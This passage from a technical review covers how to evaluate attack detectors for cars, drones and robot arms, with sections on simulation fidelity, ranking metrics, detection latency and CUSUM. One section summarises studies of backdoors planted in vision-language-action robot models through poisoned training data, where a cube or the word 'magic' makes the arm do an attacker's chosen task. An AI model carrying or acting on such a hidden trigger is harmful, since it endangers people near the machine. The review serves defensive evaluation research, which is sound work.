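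Stabili and colleagues compared 60 seconds of traffic on HackCar's bus with recordings from an unmodified road car. The two buses were about equally busy, but the comparison included only the road car's most frequent messages, which it sends 100 times a second. A detector that works on HackCar may therefore be less accurate on the more varied traffic of a full car.

In the functional test, the car drove at a steady motor speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute until the LiDAR detected an obstacle about half a metre ahead. Without an attack, the controller set the target speed to zero, and the car stopped in under a second. When the attack board began sending false speed messages 5 seconds before the obstacle appeared, the car didn't stop.

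The attacked motor received both genuine commands to stop and false commands to continue, and its speed oscillated around 6,000. A simulator in which the latest message always overrode earlier ones might have shown a constant speed, hiding a symptom that a detector could use. Stabili and colleagues did not evaluate a detector, so nobody has yet shown that the oscillation would be a reliable warning.

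### A model in place of the plant

Urbina and colleagues tested attack detection methods on recorded data from a large industrial facility, a working water-treatment testbed and a simulated power grid. A HIL rig of the kind described here belongs with the simulation, because its plant is still only a model. This is a serious objection to using the rig for claims about what the plant does, such as how far a car slides or how much damage a hidden attack can cause.

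A rig can also understate false alarms if a residual-based detector uses the same equations as the rig, because the detector's predictions will be almost perfect. Suppose normal residuals on the rig never exceed 0.2 m, so the evaluator sets the threshold at 0.3 m. On the real vehicle, wind and worn tyres push normal residuals up to 0.5 m. The detector then raises constant false alarms, or the operator raises the threshold to 0.6 m, which allows a hidden attacker to cause twice the shift estimated on the rig.

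The objection is much weaker for timing and interfaces, because the real board does the computing and the real bus carries the messages. A rig can therefore show whether a learned detector meets its deadline, whether the board drops images when overloaded, and how the controller reacts to two conflicting commands. One exception is a model whose processing time depends on the input, a weakness that the SlowTrack attack exploits. If the simulated streets are emptier than real ones, the rig will show processing times that are too short, even though the computer is real.

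### Choosing between a rig, a scale model and a full vehicle

A scale model has a small but real plant, with physical sensors, motors and tyres, and it can crash without injuring anyone. Testing on a full-size vehicle avoids doubts about scale, but the expense and danger limit how many attacks researchers can try.

| | HIL rig with a simulated plant | Scale model | Full vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
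| Main cost | Interfaces and a real-time simulator | A model car, sensors and small computers | About $250,000 for the car, as Shen and colleagues estimated, plus a track |
| Danger | Low until the rig includes powered motors | Low, mostly damage to the model | High: a successful attack can injure people |
| Repeatability | High, apart from variations in the board's timing | Medium: battery, lighting and floor change | Low: weather and surroundings change too |
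| Real parts | Controller, interfaces and often the network | The whole machine, but small and slow | Everything |

The comparison leaves out exact prices for rigs and scale models because they vary widely. Yang and colleagues' rig needed a specialised real-time simulator, while Potteiger and colleagues used small embedded boards. Stabili and colleagues list HackCar's parts and publish its design so that other laboratories can build it, but they don't give a total price.

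Scale models make repetition easy. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack versions and a no-attack condition in 90 runs of 13 seconds each, or about 20 minutes of driving. Repeating a collision 90 times with full-size cars would not be feasible.

Nguyen and colleagues report that PGD's computing overhead was 27% lower on the model car with the more powerful computer, and that the car with the simpler control system was 18% more susceptible to false steering commands. A result from one model car may therefore not hold for another, let alone for a road vehicle.

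The right platform depends on the claim being tested. A team needs only the vehicle's computer, not the rest of the vehicle, to show that its detector runs fast enough. To support a claim about braking distance, it has to test real tyres at real speed, and a rig can only help it choose which attacks to run in expensive track tests.

### Physical safeguards

When a rig's controller sends its signals only to a measuring card, the worst outcome is usually a damaged board. Once those signals drive a real motor, an attack can spin it too fast, overheat a battery or swing an arm into someone. The emergency stop that Singh and colleagues call for has to cut the motor's power directly. In HackCar, attacks start with a message on the same CAN bus that carries the motor commands, so a stop command sent over that bus could fail when an attack overrides or floods it.

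Cutting the power isn't always safe either. An arm holding a weight will drop it, so it needs a brake that engages when the power fails. A tethered drone needs a net or mat below it, and for many tests the evaluator can remove its propellers. Other limits should be physical where possible, because an attacker who has taken over the software in a test can change a speed limit in the code. Examples are a fuse that caps the current, end stops that limit the arm's reach, and a motor too weak to cause injury.

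The attack must stay on the rig. The test network should have no connection to the office network or the internet, and false satellite signals should travel through a cable, because broadcasting them could disturb nearby receivers. Before each session, somebody should press the emergency stop while the motors are running and check that it cuts their power.

A car's built-in safeguards can also distort the results. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, some extreme steering commands triggered the car's safety limits and switched it to a more cautious mode, and dropped images sometimes caused a timeout that triggered an emergency response. If a learned defence had been running, an evaluator who looked only at the outcome might have credited it with preventing harm. Evaluators should log every intervention by a safeguard and report those runs separately from runs in which the defence prevented the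 harm.

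## Whether simulated results hold on real machines

Researchers run most security tests of cars, drones and robot arms in simulators, so the value of the results depends on how closely the simulated machine behaves like the real one. Engineers call the difference the reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. It consists of several gaps, because a simulator can be accurate in one respect and badly wrong in another.

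### Four separate gaps

A simulator uses largely separate software to compute what the camera sees, how the machine moves, when each program runs and how messages travel. A better graphics engine makes a stop sign look more real but doesn't change how the simulated tyres grip the road. Each part of the simulation therefore needs its own comparison with reality.

| Channel | What simulators often simplify | Possible effect on a security test | A check against the real machine |
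|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Lens, exposure, printed colours, reflections | A printed pattern fools the detector in only one of the two settings | Run the same detector on real and simulated footage |
| Contact and motion | Friction, tyre slip, the give in a gripper | The simulated car stops in time and the real one does not | Measure stopping distances or grip forces |
| Timing | Delays, jitter, missed deadlines | A slow defence appears to respond in time | Log timestamps on the real computer under load |
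| Network | Congestion, lost messages, protocol rules | The message count looks normal while a controller acts on old data | Record the messages together with the machine's motion |

Singh and colleagues call this principle channel specificity. In their example, a realistic picture of a robot grasping an object is no evidence about the force of the grip. Similarly, video from simulators that generate images with a learned model, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, can look convincing even when the contact it shows breaks the laws of physics.

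Singh and colleagues also graded families of test environments on how well they could support a claim about real deployment. No family received the top grade for sensing, plant motion or evidence that its results carry over to reality. The three researchers judged the families against a demanding target, so a simulator that scores poorly may still be good enough for a narrower claim.

### Correlating signals from matched runs

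One way to measure agreement is to record the same signal in a real run and a matching simulated run, then check how closely the recordings match. Shen and colleagues did this for PASS with the ShapeShifter attack. They covered a portable stop sign with the attack's printed pattern and drove past it at a steady 10 mph, starting 300 feet (about 91 m) away and filming the approach with a phone on the windscreen. They made 20 real drives, with the sign in different positions, and one matching drive in the simulator. They ran the same detector on every frame and recorded its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the frame contained a stop sign.

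Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two such series rise and fall together. If *x* is the simulated score at a given moment, *y* the real one, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over the drive, then

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √( Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)² )

An *r* of 1 means the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and an *r* near 0 means they have no linear relation. Over the 20 real drives, *r* averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. Shen and colleagues count any *r* above 0.5 as strong, and concluded that the simulator was faithful enough for this kind of evaluation.

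A correlation of 0.75 means that a straight-line formula based on the simulated scores accounts for about 56% (0.75²) of the variation in the real ones. Shen and colleagues do not report how well the real drives correlate with each other, so it is hard to judge whether 0.75 is good. If two real drives typically correlated at 0.78, the simulator would be nearly as good as another real drive. All 20 correlations were statistically significant, but that adds little. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a drive of about 400 frames provides far fewer than 400 independent comparisons. Any two approaches to a sign also share a broad pattern, because the sign grows steadily in the image.

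A high *r* also doesn't mean that the scores match. Suppose the real scores in three frames are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and the simulated scores are half as large. Then *r* is 1, but with the threshold of 0.3 that Shen and colleagues used for this detector, it finds the sign in two of the real frames and none of the simulated ones. Their attempt to reproduce the original ShapeShifter results in the simulator gives better evidence on this point. The attack worked at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, compared with 11 of 15 in the original paper. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 66.4% of frames, compared with 63.5%.

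These results are good evidence that a detector under attack makes similar errors in the simulator and on the road, but they don't show that the car would stop in the same places. In the simulator, the car ran the sign at 10 mph because the attack hid the sign for 40 frames in a row. One extra detection on the real road could have kept the tracker from dropping the sign while barely changing *r*. The real car drove past the sign without trying to stop, so there was no real stop to compare with the simulated ones. No defence was running either, so the correlation can't show whether the best defence in the simulator would also be the best on the road.

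### Checking the ranking

An evaluator choosing between defences mainly needs the simulator to rank them correctly. Robotics researchers have the same need when they compare policies, the models that control a robot. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) presents SIMPLER, which runs policies trained on real data in simulated versions of real robot-arm tasks and compares their success rates with those on the real robots.

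SIMPLER uses Pearson's *r* together with a measure called Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV). Let *R*ᵢ be the real success rate of policy *i*, and *N* the number of policies. For each pair of policies,

violation(*i*, *j*) = |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| if the simulator and reality order *i* and *j* differently, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(*i*, *j*)

For each policy, MMRV finds the worst ranking error involving it, measured by the real difference in success rate between the two policies, then averages these errors over all policies. A score of zero is perfect. The table applies MMRV to four invented defences, using the robot's success rate under attack in reality and in two simulators.

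| Defence | Real arm | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 70% |
| C | 55% | 50% | 30% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| Pearson's *r* | | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MMRV | | 2.5 points | 17.5 points |

Each simulator swaps one pair of defences, so Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only rankings, is the same for both. But simulator 1 swaps B and C, which are 5 points apart on the real arm, so its MMRV is (5 + 5)/4 = 2.5. Simulator 2 swaps C and D, which are 35 points apart, so its MMRV is (35 + 35)/4 = 17.5. An evaluator who trusted simulator 2 could pick a defence that works in 20% of real attempts over one that works in 55%.

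All three measures are unreliable when there are few systems to compare. With four defences, a simulator that ranked them at random would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026) also compares four methods on each task, so it pools the results of all its tasks into 16 pairs. But if some tasks are easy and others hard in both settings, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within each task. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for the ranking within each task, which can expose such errors. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that Pearson's *r* can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

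The gap can also vary from system to system. *AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER with tests on real arms and found that it sometimes matched them well, for example in opening a drawer. But one policy that did very badly at putting an eggplant in a simulated sink had a high success rate on the real task. Similarly, a learned defence may raise false alarms on simulated images simply because it was trained on real ones. SIMPLER also compares policies without an attacker, and Singh and colleagues point out that adversarial conditions need separate validation.

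### The same attacks on simulated and real arms

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on VLA models in LIBERO and then ran three of them on a real Franka arm. TMA is a printed patch in the camera's view. TabVLA and BackdoorVLA are backdoors, planted by tampering with 4% of the training data. In the real tests, a blue cube triggered TabVLA, which makes the gripper open. BackdoorVLA needed both the cube and the word "magic" in the instruction, and then made the arm carry out a task the attacker chose instead. The real arm ran π0-fast, so the table gives the simulated results for the same model.

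| Attack | What counts as a success for the attacker | LIBERO | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMA | The task fails | 24.8% | 42.5% |
| TabVLA, visual trigger | The arm stays still throughout | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA | The arm carries out the attacker's task | 48.2% | 50.0% |

Li, Zhao and colleagues describe the real results as lower than the simulated ones, which is true when compared with the simulated averages over all three models they tested. But for π0-fast, only TabVLA did worse on the real arm than in simulation. It went from the most successful attack to the least, which gives an MMRV of 27.5 points. That figure is only a rough guide, because each attack has its own definition of success.

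TMA's higher score on the real arm may have little to do with the patch. Without the trigger, a BackdoorVLA model failed its normal task in 40% of real trials, almost as often as the model facing TMA. In LIBERO, the backdoored model failed about 24% of the time without the trigger, again close to TMA's figure. The comparison is imperfect because the model facing the patch had no backdoor, but TMA may have had almost no effect on π0-fast in either setting.

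TabVLA's fall from 94% to 20% could reflect a real gap, but other things changed too. The simulated trigger was a red dot added to the image, while the real one was a physical cube, and the tasks were different. Such mismatches can change results on their own, as may have happened when Tan and colleagues repeated their drone tests with a proportionally larger shift. The scoring may also have missed some harm. In one real attempt, the gripper opened halfway through and dropped the food it was carrying, and a rule that recognizes only motionless arms might not have counted that as a successful attack.

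Li, Zhao and colleagues write that all the real evaluations covered 200 trials, which could mean 200 for each attack or 200 in total. If each setting had only 40 trials, BackdoorVLA's 50% rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 65%.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matched its simulated and real tasks more closely. It placed a patterned ball with a 3 cm radius in the workspace of a two-armed robot and tested two VLA models, RDT and Pi0, on the same five tasks in simulation and reality. The table gives average success rates across the five tasks. The simulated figures come from the simulator's easy mode, which has a clean desktop.

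| | RDT, simulated | RDT, real | Pi0, simulated | Pi0, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ball | 58.0% | 43.2% | 75.8% | 60.2% |
| With the ball | 26.6% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 28.4% |
| Drop in points | 31.4 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 31.8 |
| Drop as a share of normal success | 54% | 59% | 51% | 53% |

Yang, Liu and colleagues divide the drop in success rate on the real robot by the drop in simulation and report that about 82% of the attack's effect carried over. But the real robot succeeded less often than the simulated one even without the attack. As a share of normal performance, the ball did slightly more harm in reality than in simulation. A transfer percentage should therefore be reported with the underlying success rates.

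Their results are also suspiciously regular, with the share that carried over falling between 79% and 84% for all ten combinations of model and task. They don't state how many real trials they ran. Even with 100 trials in each setting, chance alone would typically move each of these percentages by 13 to 25 points. An independent team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 82%.

### A defence tested in both settings

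Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested the same defence in LIBERO and on a real WidowX arm. The defence relies on the arm's joint sensors, which a printed patch can't affect. It calculates where the arm should appear in the image from the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's position, then compares this with where the VLA model's own image processing finds features that look like the arm. If the distance between the two locations exceeds a threshold, the defence raises an alarm and blocks the suspicious parts of the image until the distance falls below the threshold.

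In simulation, seven patch attacks cut the success rate of OpenVLA, one of the two models tested, to 10% or less on every group of tasks. The defence significantly raised success under attack. Wang, Xu and Li report that it was also effective on the real arm, though it may not have helped by the same amount there.

Simulation makes part of the defence's task too easy because it provides exact joint angles and an exact camera position. Trials on a real arm test this part properly, since both measurements contain errors that could make the defence detect a mismatch when there is no attacker. Ranking this defence against others on real hardware would require running them all on the same arm.

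### Calibration, randomisation and replay

Calibration, also called system identification, means measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator until it matches. Suppose a real car needs 7.1 m to stop from 10 m/s. An engineer can reproduce this in the simulator with brakes that act instantly and slow the car at 7 m/s², or with brakes that slow it at 9 m/s² after a delay of 0.16 seconds. At 20 m/s, the first version predicts a stopping distance of 28.6 m and the second predicts 25.4 m. Engineers can find out which is right by measuring the real car's stopping distance at several speeds.

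Even a well-calibrated simulator is reliable only near the conditions in which engineers collected its calibration data. They usually collect it during normal operation, but an attack often pushes the machine outside that range. For example, a tyre model fitted to gentle driving may be badly wrong when a false steering reading makes the car swerve. Calibration data for cars should therefore include hard braking and sharp turns, on a test track if necessary.

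With randomisation, the evaluator repeats the test with many values of friction, brightness or delay drawn from a plausible range, rather than looking for the one correct value. If a defence works across the whole range, an error in any one value matters less. Singh and colleagues note that this supports conclusions only about the parameters and ranges that the evaluator chose. For example, randomisation can't show how a defence handles lens glare if the simulator doesn't model glare.

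The evaluator should also account for conditions that occur together. Rain, for example, makes the road slippery and blurs the camera at the same time. If the evaluator draws grip and blur independently, few runs will combine a very slippery road with a very blurred image, and the average will understate the danger of a wet day. As with injected faults, the evaluator should report the worst results as well as the average. Attackers can also randomise conditions. Yang, Liu and colleagues varied the size, rotation and lighting of their pattern while designing it, so that it would still work when the viewpoint changed. An evaluator who varies the test conditions but uses an attack tuned to only one of them will make the defence look too strong.

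Replaying recorded data avoids the simulator's graphics, so the images contain real glare, noise and printed colours. But the recording can't respond to the car, so replay is reliable only until the system's behaviour departs from the recording. For example, if the recorded car kept a constant speed and the car under test starts braking at 2.5 m/s², then after two seconds the images show the view from 5 m further along the road than the simulated car has reached, and the mismatch keeps growing.

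Wang, Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying the detector's miss rate at each distance instead of the images, but their method does not reproduce any clusters of consecutive misses. Replay without such changes works best for counting false alarms on ordinary, attack-free drives, because a detector that only monitors the car does not change what the car does. Even a long recording covers only the weather, roads and lighting encountered during the drive.

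## Measuring detection latency

Detection latency is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm. Measuring it requires runs in which the attack's start time is known. A recording of an ordinary drive can show how often a detector raises false alarms, but not how quickly it responds to an attack. Vuong, Loukas and Gan argue in *Performance evaluation of cyber-physical intrusion detection on a robotic vehicle* that latency may matter more than accuracy, because an alarm is useless once the vehicle has veered off the road and crashed.

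### From onset to recovery

Vuong and colleagues split latency into the time to collect the data, the time to process it, and the delay from any missed detections at the start of the attack. In a hypothetical example, a detector reads its sensors once a second and needs 0.2 seconds to process each reading. If an attack begins just after a reading, the detector gets its first altered reading almost a second later. If it misses the attack in that reading, it must wait another second for the next one, and the alarm comes about 2.2 seconds after onset. A faster computer could shorten this delay by at most 0.2 seconds.

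After the alarm, the system still has to identify the attacked sensor, act and recover. Suppose a car raises an alarm 0.5 seconds after an attack starts, identifies the camera as the attacked sensor at 1.5 seconds, switches to LiDAR at 1.6 seconds and returns to the middle of its lane at 4 seconds. A paper could report any of these times as the "response time", so two papers that report 0.5 and 4 seconds may describe equally fast systems.

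For some detectors, a first alarm is only weak evidence of an attack. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, check each sensor's residuals for patterns that random noise rarely produces, such as too many positive values. They tune the monitor to a chosen false-alarm rate, so occasional alarms are normal. They treat a sensor as compromised only when the share of readings in a sliding window that raise alarms exceeds a set threshold. If that threshold were 10% of the last 100 readings, the monitor would need 11 alarms. At ten readings a second, the decision would come at least a second after the first alarm if the window contained no earlier false alarms. An evaluator should time such a detector up to the decision, because the system does not respond to the attack until then.

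*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a defence for teams of robots, limits the time between an attacker taking over a robot and that robot being shut down. Each robot must regularly have several others check its log of sensor readings and motor commands. If it doesn't collect enough approvals in time, a small trusted chip puts it into a safe mode, for example by disconnecting its motors. An attacker can't escape the check by keeping the robot silent. Because the limit covers the worst case, it helps a warehouse designer decide how far apart to keep the robots. Gandhi and colleagues mention warehouse robots that move at 8 m/s, and at that speed a compromised robot can travel another 8 m for each second of delay.

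### Counting missed attacks

A missed attack has no latency, and many studies report the average over detected attacks only. This can make a weak detector look fast, as happened in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (Rubio-Hernan, Rodolfo-Mejias and Garcia-Alfaro, 2017). In its testbed, a computer controls the speed of a small Lego car over a network, using readings of the car's distance to an obstacle. The computer adds a small random signal, called a watermark, to its commands. Genuine distance readings should show the watermark's effect. The detector compares the readings with a model's predictions and raises an alarm when the mismatch stays above a threshold for several readings in a row.

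Rubio-Hernan and colleagues intercepted the network traffic and sent the controller three kinds of false readings. One kind was old recordings. For the other two, the attacker observed the traffic to learn how the car responds, using either a simple filter or a fuller model, and then calculated readings that included the expected effect of the watermark. The first three rows of the table show results from 75 runs of each attack. The last row is a recalculation that counts each missed attack as 60 seconds.

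| | Old recordings | Simple filter | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection time | 18.81 s | 10.17 s | 6.08 s |
| Detection ratio | 40% | 18% | 12% |
| Attacked samples not flagged | 64.06% | 85.20% | 88.63% |
| Average with misses counted as 60 s | 43.5 s | 51.0 s | 53.5 s |

The attack with the shortest average detection time, 6.08 seconds, was also the one that the detector caught least often. Rubio-Hernan and colleagues explain that an attacker who calculates readings needs a short period to get them right and synchronise them with the real ones. The detector can notice errors during this period but rarely notices the attack afterwards, so the average mostly comes from attacks that went wrong at the start.

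The recalculation assumes that the detection ratio is the share of runs in which the detector raised an alarm. The paper's definition is unclear, and 18% of 75 runs is 13.5, which is not a whole number, so the ratio may instead be the share of time under attack. Lowering the cutoff so that misses count as 20 seconds instead of 60 would also nearly erase the differences between the three attacks.

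A better method is to plot the share of attacks detected against the time since onset. The curve shows how many attacks the detector caught before any given deadline, and for a weak detector it levels off far below 100%. Evaluators who need a single number can use the median latency over all runs, counting each miss as longer than the run. If the detector misses more than half of the attacks, the median is "not detected".

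### False alarms per hour

A detection latency is hard to interpret without the detector's false-alarm rate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) defines this rate as the expected share of attack-free readings that raise an alarm. Its inverse is the average run length, the average number of readings before a false alarm. Multiplying the run length by the time between readings gives the mean time between false alarms.

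At ten readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of 1 in 36,000 readings. Counting flagged readings can exaggerate the problem, because an operator experiences 20 flagged readings in a row as one alarm. Evaluators should therefore count separate alarms and divide the attack-free running time by that number to get the average time between false alarms.

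An alarm that is already sounding when an attack starts is a false alarm, not an instant detection. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistical theory of detecting changes, measures expected delay only over cases with no alarm before the change. Evaluators can do the same by counting runs with an alarm before the attack as false alarms and leaving them out of the latency figures.

### CUSUM, a detector with memory

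According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a higher alarm threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a common detection rule, shows how this works. It adds up residuals over time, so that a small but persistent error eventually raises an alarm. In its simplest form, the rule is

*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*| − *d*), with an alarm when *S* exceeds *T*

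*S* is the running sum, |*r*| is the size of the latest residual, *d* is an allowance for normal noise, and *T* is the threshold. Readings with a residual below *d* reduce the sum, which can't fall below zero. A learned detector that gives each reading an anomaly score can use the same rule with the score in place of |*r*|.

Suppose *d* is 0.3 and an attack holds |*r*| at 0.55, with ten readings a second. Each reading then adds 0.25 to the sum. Starting from zero, the sum reaches exactly 1.0 at the fourth reading, so the alarm comes at the fifth reading with *T* = 1.0 and at the ninth with *T* = 2.0. If the attack began just after a reading, the latencies are 0.5 and 0.9 seconds. A weaker attack takes longer to detect. With |*r*| at 0.4 and *T* = 1.0, the alarm comes at the 11th reading, and an attack that keeps |*r*| at or below 0.3 never triggers one.

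The extra 0.4 seconds of latency can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that without an attack |*r*| is 0.05 in 80% of readings and 0.55 in the other 20%, at random. The sum then moves up or down in steps of 0.25. The first step up from zero takes an average of 1/0.2 = 5 readings. Each further step takes 5 readings plus four times as many as the step before, because the sum falls back an average of four times before it rises and must regain the lost step each time. The sum therefore takes an average of 5 + 25 + 105 + 425 + 1,705 = 2,265 readings to rise the five steps needed to exceed 1.0, and 582,525 to rise the nine steps needed to exceed 2.0.

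| Threshold *T* | Detection latency | Mean time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 s | 3.8 minutes |
| 2.0 | 0.9 s | 16 hours |

Murguia and Ruths use a more general version of this calculation, dividing the range from zero to the threshold into many small steps. With it, an engineer can choose a false-alarm rate and then find the matching threshold. They also show that if the allowance *d* is smaller than the average normal residual, the sum keeps growing without any attack, and the detector raises false alarms however high the threshold is. Before comparing CUSUM with a detector that judges each reading separately, they tune both to the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, the more sensitive detector would usually look faster.

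The 16-hour interval in the table depends on the readings being independent. Real noise often comes in clusters, which make false alarms more frequent. For example, a gust of wind can push a drone off course for several seconds. An evaluator should therefore check the calculated interval against long attack-free runs on the real machine.

The latencies in the table assume that the sum is zero at onset. If noise has already raised it to 0.75, the lower threshold triggers an alarm at the second reading instead of the fifth. Gary Lorden, the statistician whose work is the subject of *Beyond boundaries*, proposed measuring the delay under the worst possible history. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes this measure as pessimistic. Pessimism is reasonable in a security test if the attacker can watch the detector's output and wait until the sum is zero. If not, the average delay over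 random onsets is more realistic.

According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. But his result applies to a version of CUSUM that uses the probability of each reading with and without the change. Murguia and Ruths point out that the probabilities under attack are unknown, because the attacker can choose any sequence of false values. CUSUM is therefore a sensible baseline for a learned detector, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it is the best choice against an attacker.

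### How far the vehicle travels in that time

A latency in seconds is hard to interpret until the evaluator converts it into distance for a particular vehicle. Suppose an attack hides an obstacle 20 m ahead of a car moving at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). The detector's alarm triggers braking at 6 m/s², and all delays other than detection add up to 0.2 seconds. Braking to a stop takes 13.4² / (2 × 6), or about 15 m, which leaves 5 m for the delays. The car covers 5 m in about 0.38 seconds. Subtracting the other 0.2 seconds leaves just under 0.18 seconds for detection.

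| Detection latency | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.0 m | Stops 1 m before the obstacle |
| 0.5 s | 9.4 m | Hits it at 7.2 m/s (16 mph) |
| 0.9 s | 14.7 m | Hits it at 10.8 m/s (24 mph) |
| 1.3 s or more | 20 m | Hits it at full speed |

Both CUSUM settings are too slow here. To meet the deadline with ten readings a second, the detector would have to raise an alarm at the first altered reading, which requires a threshold below 0.25. But then normal readings of 0.55 would also trigger alarms, about twice a second. No threshold meets the deadline without these false alarms, so the designer would need more frequent readings, a less noisy sensor or a slower car. If the obstacle were 30 m away, the deadline would be 0.92 seconds. Even the higher threshold would then be fast enough, though the car would stop only 0.3 m short of the obstacle.

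The same threshold can be good or useless depending on the speed and distance at which the attack begins. An evaluator can calculate the deadline for each scenario in advance and report the share of attacks the detector caught in time. A detector that always takes 0.3 seconds would fail every test with an obstacle at 20 m, but one that takes 0.1 seconds in half the runs and 0.9 seconds in the rest would pass half of them, despite its longer average.

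### Latencies measured on a small robot

Vuong and colleagues tested their detector on a four-wheeled robot. The detector was a decision tree, a set of simple rules learned from data. One version used only data from the robot's computer, such as network traffic and processor load. The other also used physical data on wheel speed, vibration and power consumption. The attacks flooded the network, injected rogue commands, or used malware to delay network traffic or overload the processor. The table gives the average latency for each attack.

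| Attack | Attack periods | Computer data only | With physical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flood | 1 | 1.02 s | 1.00 s |
| Rogue commands | 2 | 2.18 s | 1.25 s |
| Malware, network | 3 | 1.85 s | 1.65 s |
| Malware, processor | 3 | 1.34 s | 1.07 s |

About one second of each latency comes from collecting and processing the data, since the robot updated most of its measurements only once a second. The rest is the delay before the detector first recognised the attack. Vuong and colleagues conclude that physical data reduced the latency for all four attacks. The evidence is strongest for rogue commands, which made the robot jitter. For the network flood, the only evidence is a 0.02-second difference in one attack period.

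The network flood also shows that a detector can become less accurate with little change in latency. Adding physical data raised the share of attacked samples that the detector missed from 7% to 41%, but latency hardly changed because the detector recognised the start of the attack and missed parts of it later.

The false alarms make the latencies hard to interpret. On data held back from training, the detectors flagged between 5% and 32% of attack-free samples. Under Vuong and colleagues' calculation, a detector permanently in alarm would have a latency of 1.00 second for every attack, the best possible result. They also trained a separate detector for each attack type, so a robot that had to recognise all four would need to run them together, and their false alarms would add up. The robot was mounted on a stand with its wheels off the ground, which made the runs easy to repeat but removed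 the vibration and changing load of real driving.

In his doctoral thesis, *Cyber-physical intrusion detection for robotic vehicles*, Vuong (2017) replaced the decision tree with a more accurate neural network that was too demanding for the robot's computer. The robot sent its data to a remote server for analysis, so the latency also included the time to send the data and receive the answer. Vuong worked out the conditions under which this is practical, mainly that the server must finish one check before the next is due. If detection depends on a network connection, an attacker can also delay the alarm by flooding the network.

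### Latencies measured on drones

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tests a detector on a PX4 drone in software-in-the-loop simulation. The detector uses a simple model of the drone's motion to predict its next state. It averages the prediction errors over a short window and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold based on normal flight. The tests used two attacks, one that slowly increased the errors in the motion sensors and one that added small, irregular delays to the control loop.

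On average, the alarm came 6.8 seconds before visible instability in the sensor attack and 5.1 seconds before it in the timing attack. These figures are lead times, the warning a detector gives before harm, rather than latencies. Lead time is useful because an engineer can compare it with the time the drone needs to land or switch controllers. But it depends on how quickly the attack does harm. If the sensor errors grew half as fast, the lead time might be longer even though the detector was no better.

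The paper's introduction gives times that are probably closer to latencies, with alarms after about 12 seconds for the sensor attack and 8 seconds for the timing attack. It says an ordinary residual-based detector responded to the sensor attack only after a clear tracking error appeared, at about 40 seconds. These figures are hard to reconcile with the lead times. If the alarm came at 12 seconds and instability became visible 6.8 seconds later, the drone would have been visibly unstable at about 19 seconds, long before the tracking error became clear. The two sets of figures may come from different flights or use different definitions of instability. Reporting onset, alarm and first harm on the same clock avoids this confusion.

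Ganiuly and colleagues observed no false alarms in 20 flights without an attack, but do not state how long the flights lasted. If each lasted a minute, seeing no false alarms in 20 minutes would still be compatible with an average of one about every seven minutes. If they also used these flights to set the threshold, the detector had an advantage that it would not have on new flights.

*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) reports latency together with a false-alarm rate. The attack uses false satellite-navigation signals to move a whole swarm while keeping the drones' apparent formation intact. The detector compares signals across drones, because signals from a nearby transmitter differ between drones in ways that signals from a distant satellite do not. It runs one test a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 3,600, or about one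 an hour.

At this setting, the detector caught 96% to 100% of slow takeovers within a minute. In one favourable case, in which the swarm was turning and had precise measurements of signal frequency, it raised an alarm 1.5 seconds after the takeover, by which time the attacker had moved the swarm 1.5 m. The one-minute result is the better guide to general performance. One false alarm an hour may be too many. If false alarms occur at random, about 39% of half-hour flights would have at least one, so operators would need a less drastic response than landing the swarm each time.

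### How F1 scores hide late alarms

Many papers on learned detectors report no latency at all. They evaluate the detector on a recorded time series, such as a log of sensor readings, and report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged readings that really were under attack, and recall is the share of attacked readings that the detector flagged. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

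F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

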